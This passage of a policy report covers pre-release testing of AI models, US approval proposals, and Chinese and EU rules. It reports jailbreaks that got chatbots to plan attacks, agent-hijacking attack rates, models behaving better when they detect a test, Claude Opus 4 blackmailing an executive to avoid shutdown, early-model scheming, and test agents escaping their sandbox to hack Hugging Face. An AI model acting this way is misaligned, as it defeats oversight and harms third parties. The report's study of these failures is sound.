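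Pre-emption also stops states from experimenting, as California did with SB 1047 and SB 53. If the technology is changing too fast for Congress to know the right rule, a national rule that prevents fifty legislatures from testing alternatives seems hard to justify. A three-year limit partly answers this objection, because Congress would have to revisit its decision. But three years is a long time in AI, longer than the period between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the arrival of Mythos.

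### Objections to approval power

#### Weak tests and delay

Critics say the science of testing is too weak to support deciding whether a company may sell its product. CAISI's own work gives them some support. The center is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps someone carry out a harmful task, which is one of the main things an approval agency would need to know. Officials should be cautious about banning a model based on a measurement they cannot yet agree on.

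The effect of weak tests depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Hassett's version, weak tests would keep nearly every model off the market, because no developer could prove its model safe. The Senate draft seems to put the burden on the government, which would have to judge a particular model unsafe and be ready to defend that judgement in court. Weak tests would then let some dangerous models through but would not block ordinary ones.

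Trump's main objection was delay. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the frontier by four to seven months. On that estimate, a 90-day wait could use up 43 to 75 per cent of that lead, but a 30-day wait would use up only 14 to 25 per cent. The actual loss would be smaller because a developer can run its own final tests while officials run theirs, though it would be larger if officials regularly asked for more time. Congress could prevent such extensions by letting a developer release its model when the period ends unless the government has given written reasons for blocking it.

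#### Large firms and political misuse

Requiring approval would also favour large firms, as other compliance costs do, and a start-up might run out of money while it waited. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would exempt most start-ups, but the NSA keeps its threshold secret, so a small developer has to ask whether it is covered. Publishing a rough description of the threshold would help and would reveal much less than publishing the tests.

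Political misuse is a more serious concern. A president who could block a model might use that power against a company that had criticised him, or approve a friendly company's model in return for support. The new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. One of its four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC, which would enforce the Coons bill. Officials could therefore misuse even a disclosure law by investigating only companies they disliked.

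The government already has considerable power over releases, as the Fable 5 episode showed. A statute that defined the relevant dangers, required written findings and gave companies a quick hearing before a judge would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. The statute would also have to restrict the use of other powers to control releases, or an administration that disliked the new procedure could keep using export controls.

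#### Constitutional limits

When Trump signed the June order, the White House itself said it was not overseeing AI models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", the law firm King & Spalding reports. Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

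Courts have not settled whether the constitutional limits on prior restraint apply to AI models. The most relevant precedent concerns encryption, which the government once controlled as a weapon. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code online was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. A developer publishing a model's weights could make a similar argument. But programmers read source code to exchange ideas, whereas nobody can learn much by reading billions of weights, so a court might treat weights more like a machine than a text.

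An approval law would be most likely to survive in court if it concerned what a model can do and not the opinions it expresses. A rule against releasing a model that can break into hospital computer systems is easier to defend than one against releasing a politically biased model. The law could also borrow safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court's 1965 decision on film censorship, which required the censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a judge. The Senate draft's right of challenge partly provides these safeguards, but under *Freedman* the government would have to be the one to go to court.

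A president cannot create a general licensing system by order without authority from Congress or the Constitution, so such a system would need a statute to survive a lawsuit. The June order avoids this problem by stating that it does not create a licensing requirement.

### An industry standards body and the British position

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body run by the industry. It could pay testers more than the government does and revise its tests without waiting for legislators, which would address many of the complaints about weak science and slow rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority plays a similar role for American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and it writes rules, inspects firms and can expel them, but a federal agency supervises it and can reject its rules.

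That example is encouraging because of the supervision. A body that answered only to AI companies would have the same conflict of interest as an auditor who depends on a client, and its largest members could write standards that suited their models. It would also struggle to discipline a developer that left. A body backed by statute, whose tests government experts could repeat, would be much stronger than another voluntary accord, but industry would only partly run it.

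Britain has a respected testing institute but has also held back from compulsory tests. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Britain buys most of its frontier models from abroad, so it has some reason to want common rules, since a developer could respond to a strict British test by releasing its model there later than elsewhere. But countries often agree on a standard after one of them has shown that it works. If every government waits for the others, officials will be able to see a model before the public does only through voluntary agreements with developers.

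## What guardrails and tests before release miss

Early access to a model helps officials only if they can tell whether it is safe. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, showed that guardrails can easily fail in products already on sale. Its staff posed as would-be attackers and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning terrorist attacks. All four produced plans that GAO judged workable, each in less than 12 hours.

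### GAO's test of four chatbots

For *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, GAO chose the four most-used platforms and, with expert advice, two scenarios: a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D, so readers cannot tell which company's product gave which plan.

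Every platform suggested a method and specific targets. The two bombing plans included an exact date and time, while one of the grid plans gave only a season. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The safeguards reacted in every case, by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO's staff got past them with techniques that were already common.

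Guha and colleagues would ask what the chatbots added to what a person could already find. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots turned it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. To measure the time saved properly, one would also have to time similar people using an ordinary search engine.

The test has other limits. GAO tested each platform on one scenario, once. Getting past a guardrail once shows that it can fail, but gives almost no idea how often it does, and nobody can use the results to rank the four companies. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that GAO counted a plan as viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions", and that it did not test every step. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that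 one plan put roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets.

OpenAI and Google replied that GAO had used older models, and all four companies said they had improved their safeguards since. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings but did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from its system. GAO made no recommendations, including on whether Congress should require stricter tests before release or closer monitoring afterwards.

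### A score is a minimum

A test records what a model did under the conditions the tester chose. With more time, better tools or a more skilful tester, the same model may do something much worse.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the federal testing centre, gives a clear example from January 2025. Staff tested how often an outsider could trick an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as sending emails, into following malicious instructions. The agent was built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Staff then developed new attacks with help from British testers, and the strongest of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time against the same model. When they tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent.

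A developer that had stopped after the first round could have honestly reported the 11 per cent figure. A bad result is therefore much stronger evidence than a good one. A law that treats a low score as proof of safety rewards companies for testing badly. The same applies to tests for dangerous abilities. If a model fails to hack a computer in ten minutes, the tester has learned little about what it could do in a week.

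### What an average leaves out

Tests often give each question equal weight and report the share a model answers correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) studied how much such averages hide. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 models on them.

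The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent, with scores ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so their figures probably understate how well models handle simple questions in general. They did not test guardrails or dangerous requests, but the arithmetic matters for safety because an attacker can try again. Suppose a guardrail blocks 97 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 20 attempts then has a 46 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97²⁰). Real attempts are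 not independent, and a company may suspend the account after a few, but a developer that publishes only the 97 per cent figure does not show how likely repeated attempts are to succeed.

An average score can also hide a weak ability. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception with 2,876 items, models counted correctly only 4.6 to 27.5 per cent of the time, even as their overall accuracy rose. GPT-6 Astra still trailed the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour and linking abstract concepts to images. Similarly, a safety score that combines results on bomb-making, fraud and self-harm could improve while the guardrails on one of them got worse.

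### Models that recognise a test

Testers usually have to invent situations for a model before release, and the model may detect that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 conversations and records of agents' work, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

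Tests before release can miss harmful behaviour because a model may behave differently when it concludes that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put models in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it concluded that it was in a test.

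The researchers did not control what the model believed, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference. A model could also say it suspects a test without acting on that suspicion. Still, the figures suggest that a test can make a model look far safer than it would be in use, and testers have begun to treat this as a practical obstacle. In early 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined versions of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It found no egregious misconduct, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results were weak evidence either way.

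Better tests could draw on records of real use or give the agent real software. But a realistic hacking test needs something close to a real network, which makes an escape by the agent more dangerous.

### Tools and updates added later

A model that is safe in a chat window may become unsafe once it can use a browser. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could visit websites and use a computer on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* (2025), CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, then tested the released product and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. But CAISI combined them with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI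 fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI would not have found this problem by testing the language model and the surrounding software separately. Later changes to the software also matter, and the developers in *Silent Updates* gave customers few ways to detect them.

An update can also pass its tests with a fault that none of them measures. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company had no specific test for flattery. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had produced good results, and it gave these more weight than the view of some expert testers that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It began to withdraw the update three days later, after users complained.

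### Agents that left their test environments

All these failures concern what happens when people use a model. In July 2026 OpenAI's models harmed another company while OpenAI was still testing them. Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) covered the company's first disclosure of the break-in at the model host Hugging Face. OpenAI later published a technical report with a fuller sequence of events:

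1. In May, agents undergoing hacking tests began to communicate with one another through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Nobody had intended this.
2. In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage.
3. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get out of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the tests ran, and reach the internet.
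4. They broke into Hugging Face, using credentials that other organisations had left exposed online. They also attacked parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

According to OpenAI, the agents did this as a by-product of trying to solve the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the factors that help explain the agents' conduct. An agent rewarded only for success has little reason to stop when the permitted methods fail.

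Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. Most of the activity came from the research model, which a government review tied to public release would have missed. Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that its agents had left test environments and hacked other systems, and the European Commission has since questioned both companies.

OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. This justifies disabling refusals, but not running the agents without a separate system to monitor them. OpenAI concluded that the system-level guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe, so its customers were better protected in this respect than Hugging Face was.

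Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. The Hugging Face incident supports his argument, because the people at risk had no contract with OpenAI and no way to know about the tests. A law could require developers to isolate powerful agents, monitor them with a system the agents cannot alter, and report early warnings like the unexpected messages in May.

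Developers could object that such rules would involve officials in their research and slow down safety tests. The rules should therefore depend on a model's abilities, much as laboratories take stricter precautions with smallpox than with yeast. They should also govern containment and leave the developer free to choose its experiments.

### Tests that changed a release

Testing before release has also prevented harm. The best-known case is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. In an earlier case, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic also found in its own tests that early versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions. The company trained the model further before releasing it that May.

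Government testers have been better at finding weaknesses in guardrails when companies gave them inside information. In *Strengthening Our Safeguards Through Collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic describes giving the testers prototypes of its filters, and versions of the model with and without protection. They found one weakness serious enough that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of patching them. OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access to its protections against biological misuse, and received more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities.

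| Test | Access | Time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, by Anthropic | Full, inside the company | During development | Anthropic withheld the model from the public |
| Claude Opus 4, by Apollo | An early version | Before training was complete | Further training, then release |
| Claude's filters, by CAISI and UK AISI | Prototypes, with protections on and off | Repeated access during development | Anthropic redesigned its safeguards |
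| OpenAI's biological safeguards, by UK AISI | Details and versions the public never saw | From May 2025, about two months before ChatGPT Agent's release | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, by Apollo | Early versions | Less than two weeks before release | No firm conclusion |
| Four chatbots, by GAO | Products on public sale | Under 12 hours for each plan | Companies reported later improvements |

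The useful tests came early enough for the developer to change the model, and the testers usually had more access than a customer does. Too few cases are public to show that this access made the difference. Companies have more reason to publicise a problem they fixed than one they left in a released model, so nobody can tell from these examples how often testing succeeds. In every case the developer decided how to respond to the results.

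### Disclosure, better tests and monitoring

More disclosure would help most where a developer knows something important that its published score leaves out. The developer could publish the number of attempts behind each result, the worst category as well as the average, the exact version tested, and how long outsiders had to test it. Readers could then tell a score that held up under two months of attacks from one that nobody had seriously challenged. Reporting these facts would take little effort and reveal few secrets. Regulators also need prompt reports of near misses, since the agents' unauthorised messages in May were a useful warning only to people who knew about them.

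A developer can't disclose an ability it never found in its model. If a tester uses weak attacks, or the model behaves well because it recognises the test, a complete and honest report will still be misleading. Fixing this requires better testing, with skilled attackers, repeated attempts, realistic settings and enough time. An approval agency would need all of these before it could rely heavily on a pass, although it could act on a serious failure immediately.

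Some problems appear only in use, because testers cannot try every tool that customers will connect to a model or every trick that people will later discover. Developers therefore have to watch for misuse, retest the system after significant changes, and be ready to withdraw an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. GAO's experience suggests that companies should monitor users over time, because each platform detected something wrong but its user still obtained a plan. Such monitoring reduces privacy, since a company cannot look for patterns of misuse without examining its customers' conversations.

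For an open-weight model, this last protection is largely missing, so the developer has to find the serious problems before it publishes the weights.

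## China's checks on training data and model answers before release

Since 2023, China has required companies to assess generative AI services before opening them to the public. A company must check its training data, test the model's answers against fixed pass marks and explain both to officials, so the Chinese system combines disclosure with testing. But the tests mainly cover what a model says, above all about politics, so a model could pass all of them and still be able to help someone break into a computer network.

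### How a company files a service

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but a chatbot open to everyone can clearly spread opinions. Unlike SB 53's requirements, which depend on compute and revenue, this duty depends on the service's audience, so a small Chinese start-up may have to file.

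The Measures exempt companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Similar rules in the United States would therefore not have covered the internal research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

A filing has four main steps:

1. The company checks its data, model and safeguards against a technical standard, or hires an outside assessor to do so. Under the 2024 version of the standard, it marks each requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and attaches evidence.
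2. If the company did the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance sign the report.
3. It applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.
4. Once the national office has completed the filing, the company can offer the service to the public. It must display the model's name and filing number.

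A company that fails a requirement can still continue its application by showing that another measure is equally safe or describing how it will comply later. An app that only calls a model already on file just has to be registered with the local office, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Although the process is called "filing", it works much more like an approval process. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were putting large batches of questions to models from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. After a launch, officials can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct violations, and they can block foreign services that break the rules. Providers that find illegal content must remove it, retrain the model and report the problem.

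### The pass marks

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, set numerical requirements for these duties. A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, succeeded it in November 2025 and kept nearly all the figures. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the new standard. It is formally a recommended standard, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing.

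Both versions list 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 cover commercial violations, infringements of personal rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine.

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company checks a sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company cannot use that source. After collection, the company samples again, filters everything, and then checks the resulting training data by hand and with software.

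To test the model, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. It also needs two sets of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. The model should refuse to answer the first set but answer the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as gender and health. The second set prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every question about politics.

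The table applies the 2025 standard to two imaginary text services.

| Check | Pass mark | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 training items, checked by hand | At least 96% acceptable | 3,880 (97%) | 3,920 (98%) |
| 10% of training data, checked by software | At least 98% acceptable | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| 1,000 answers, checked by hand | At least 90% acceptable | 930 (93%) | 970 (97%) |
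| 1,000 answers, checked by software | At least 90% acceptable | 94% | 98% |
| 300 questions it should refuse | At least 95% refused | 288 (96%) | 297 (99%) |
| 300 questions it should answer | At most 5% refused | 12 (4%) | 27 (9%) |
| Result | | Passes | Fails |

Service B has cleaner data and safer answers than Service A, but it fails because it refuses too many legitimate questions. Its developer would have to loosen the guardrails and test again. Few Western safety proposals penalize excessive caution, although a chatbot that refuses ordinary medical questions can also do harm.

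The 90 per cent mark is weak protection against a rare but serious fault. If the company writes exactly 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of the 50 on terrorism. A model could give unacceptable answers to all 25 and still score 97.5 per cent. The company also writes its own questions, and the prescribed method does not require testers to keep trying after a refusal, as a determined attacker would.

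The standard deals better with the objection that fixed tests go out of date. Its categories and pass marks stay the same, but companies must update the test questions at least monthly and their lists of banned keywords at least weekly. They must also reassess a model after any important update. Regulators can therefore keep a test roughly current without a new law, provided new risks fit the existing categories.

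### Political content and severe risks

Weapons and loss of control do not fit those categories well. In 2024, TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these risks. The 2025 standard leaves this passage out, though it adds a duty to look for back doors in models.

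Some of the 31 risks overlap with severe risks. For example, a tester could count bomb-making instructions as a danger to national security or to people's health. But that test would show only whether the model gives an unacceptable answer to a particular question. It would not show how much the model could help an attacker who had removed its guardrails, or whether an agent could escape from a test environment.

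The system's political controls are much more developed. The standard requires companies to make answers conform more closely to "mainstream perception" as well as to scientific knowledge, and a state that punishes dissent has great influence over what appears mainstream. This is the kind of political misuse that critics of approval power fear in the United States. The sampling method is not itself political, and another government could apply it to questions about explosives or fraud, but it would need legal limits to prevent officials from adding political opinions to the list.

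### What the state learns and what the public learns

Under the Measures, officials can require a provider to explain the sources and types of its training data, how people labelled the data and how its algorithms work. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, which largely avoids the conflict between disclosure and trade secrets in xAI's lawsuit. But this does not help a novelist find out whether a developer copied her book.

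The public receives a summary of the service's models and algorithms, and a description of its intended users, its limitations and the personal information it collects. Neither version of the standard requires the company to publish its assessment report or test scores. Customers can look up a filing number to confirm that the service completed the process, but the lookup doesn't show its score.

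The 2024 document advised companies to publish a summary of the parts of their data that involve intellectual property, and to let outsiders ask how the company used particular data. The second measure resembled the membership access that Shen and colleagues found authors need. The 2025 standard dropped both recommendations.

The standard did add detail on checking the data in private. An assessor must sample at least 4,000 items for personal information, and the data fails that check if even one item contains such information without the person's consent or another legal basis. The rule is demanding for a model trained on much of the internet. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University group that translated the standard, doubts how far regulators can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing models quickly.

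### Numbers, delay and cost

The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October 2026 and that local offices had registered another 955 apps or features. At the end of June the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Filings grew by 26 per cent in those four months and registrations by 60 per cent. The faster growth in registrations suggests that many companies take the easier route of building on a model already on file.

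These totals show that the regulator can process about two filings a day, but not how long each company waited or how many failed. The Measures set no deadline for a decision. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed at first for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months. This is only one company's experience, but a wait of several months would set a company back in an industry that moves so quickly.

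Apple began offering Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024. It completed the Chinese filing for tablets and laptops only in November 2026, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The filing record does not show how much of this gap was due to the regulator and how much to Apple's own plans.

The sampling itself should cost a large developer little. In the example above, people check 4,000 training items, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal tests. At three minutes each, that would take 280 hours, or seven weeks of work for one person. The continuing work probably costs more, since the company must maintain a list of 10,000 keywords, employ people to monitor the service and have a person review every example used to train the model to be safe. A start-up can avoid part of this by using another company's filed model, though it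 then depends on that company.

The official list is also a poor record of updates. In September and October 2026, only one service changed its filed information. Developers must have updated many more of the 1,112 services that were listed by the end of August, so users cannot tell from a filing number whether they have the version that the company tested.

### Open-weight releases

The Measures do not mention open weights. They regulate organisations that provide a service to the public, including through an interface for other software, and it is doubtful whether publishing a model for download counts as providing a service. A company that uses the downloaded model to run a public chatbot in China clearly provides a service, and must file or register.

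Even if Moonshot had filed a chatbot based on its Kimi K3 model, the required checks would have covered the chatbot's answers to questions about the 31 risks, but not the hacking ability that the British and American governments tested.

The national standard has stricter rules for companies that install models on phones and other devices. These companies must include a filter, keep safety logs and send security updates when the device is online. These measures can preserve some control over a model that runs outside the company's servers, but someone who downloads only the weights can run the model without the filter, logs or updates.

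Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China already has the machinery to deal with a model as capable as Mythos. Officials can keep a chatbot off the domestic market, but to deal with the danger that Mythos posed, they would have to test models for hacking ability and extend the checks to the release of weights and to internal use. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports warnings from policy analysts that regulation may soon change as Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 approach the frontier. Stricter rules would reduce the risk of irreversibly releasing a dangerous model, but could also weaken the open-weight strategy behind much of the industry's success.

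### The law planned in late 2026

China has no comprehensive AI law. Chambers, a legal guide, says the country earlier moved away from a single statute towards narrower rules, including a December 2025 draft on chatbots that imitate human personalities. In 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, returned to the broader plan and put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The national legislature also included AI in its 2025 and 2026 work plans, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* says no official draft is public.

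On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on comprehensive AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the agency also wants safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal deployment, the new standards could apply to models that the 2023 Measures exempt.

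Wang also mentioned the year's AI safety incidents around the world and said that a Chinese model had recently helped in the response to one of them. He was probably referring to Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标* (2026) quotes his call for countries to develop safety standards together and coordinate their warnings about risks and software flaws. Those aims address severe risks much more directly than the current pass marks do, but the government has not yet said what a developer would have to test or whether a bad result would stop it from publishing a model's weights.

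## The EU AI Act: disclosure and testing in one law

The European Union's AI Act also makes developers test their most capable models, but it deals directly with the severe risks that China's pass marks mostly leave out. Developers of general-purpose models must keep records for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is capable enough, its developer must also look for severe risks and reduce them. No official has to approve a release in advance, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand a developer's records, test its model and keep the model off the market.

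### The duties that apply to one large model

Suppose the company in the SB 53 example, which has $5 billion in revenue and trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, also wants to offer the model in Europe. Training used 20 times the 10²⁵ operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to the public or the EU market. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, so European officials may hear of the model during training, while Californian officials would not. The company can argue that its model is less dangerous than the compute suggests, and the Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities.

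*Article 53* lists four duties for the developer of any general-purpose model, and *Article 55* adds four more for models with systemic risk. The AI Office in the table is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The text of Article 53 used here is the Commission's online version, and the text of Article 55 is a copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk.

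| Duty | Models covered | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents | All, with an open-source exemption | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Guide to the model's abilities and limits | All, with an open-source exemption | Companies that build on the model |
| Copyright policy | All | No general duty to publish |
| Training-data summary | All | The public |
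| Evaluation, including simulated attacks | Systemic risk only | AI Office, on request |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Systemic risk only | AI Office, on request |
| Reports of serious incidents | Systemic risk only | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Security of the model and its hardware | Systemic risk only | AI Office, on request |

*Annex XI* (2024), by the European Parliament and Council, lists the contents of the technical documents, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the developer trained it, the compute used and the origin of the data. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter set of facts under *Annex XII*, which still includes the type and origin of the training data. The developer must keep both sets up to date. A start-up therefore has a legal claim to current information about a model it depends on,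 but not to notice of every changed filter.

A developer need not prepare either set of documents if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption does not apply to open models with systemic risk, whose release could do the most damage.

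### The template for training data

The training-data summary must follow a form that the AI Office issued in July 2025, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers fill in these fields:

| Part of the form | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Identification | Its own name, the exact model versions, any model they modify, and the date of EU release |
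| Overall data | Types of data, a size band for each type, kinds of content, languages, and the latest collection date |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has licences, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour; collection dates; kinds of site; a list of leading domains |
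| User data | Whether it trained on chats with its models or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models produced it |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books it scanned itself |
| Data processing | How it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content |

The size bands are very wide. For text they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Thinking Machines' Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens of mixed data, and readers would learn at most that its text exceeded 10 trillion tokens. A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of that type used in training.

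The developer ranks the domain names of the websites it scraped by how much content it took from each and publishes the top 10 per cent. A small or medium-sized company publishes the top 5 per cent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. If two developers each scraped 20 million domains, the large one would list 2 million and the small one 1,000. A national newspaper would probably appear on the longer list, but a novelist with a small website might not. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. This resembles membership access, but it is voluntary and covers websites, not works. A novelist whose book was taken from a pirate library could learn at most that the developer had scraped the library.

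Data that someone else has scraped and published falls under a different heading. A developer that uses Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, can name and link to the archive without listing the domains in it.

The form is still much more specific than California's AB 2013. It also requires a developer that trained on another model's answers to name that model if it is on the market, which would fill a gap that Chae and colleagues found in the documentation of open-weight models. After further training on new data, the developer updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

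### The summaries published so far

The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a search in January 2026 that found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search did find four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that may not have been intended as a summary. The paper assesses these five documents against 242 criteria for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

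| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik, SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The other results suggest that the form is not too hard for a small organisation to complete. But Blankvoort and colleagues assessed the documents, not the training data, so a high score does not show that a list is accurate. Bria also had less to disclose because it trained only on licensed data.

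The largest companies were slower. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and its description of the training data fell far short of the detail in the template, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. By July 2026 Maynard, who compiles the summaries into a dataset, had found completed templates for eleven models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. In August the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported a much higher count, including dedicated pages at Google, Anthropic and Mistral that its researchers had found almost by accident.

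These counts come from different searches, so better detection may explain part of the growth. Still, the timing suggests that the largest developers took the duty more seriously once fines were close. They may be slower to comply for older models, since those on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027.

### How the Code of Practice handles testing

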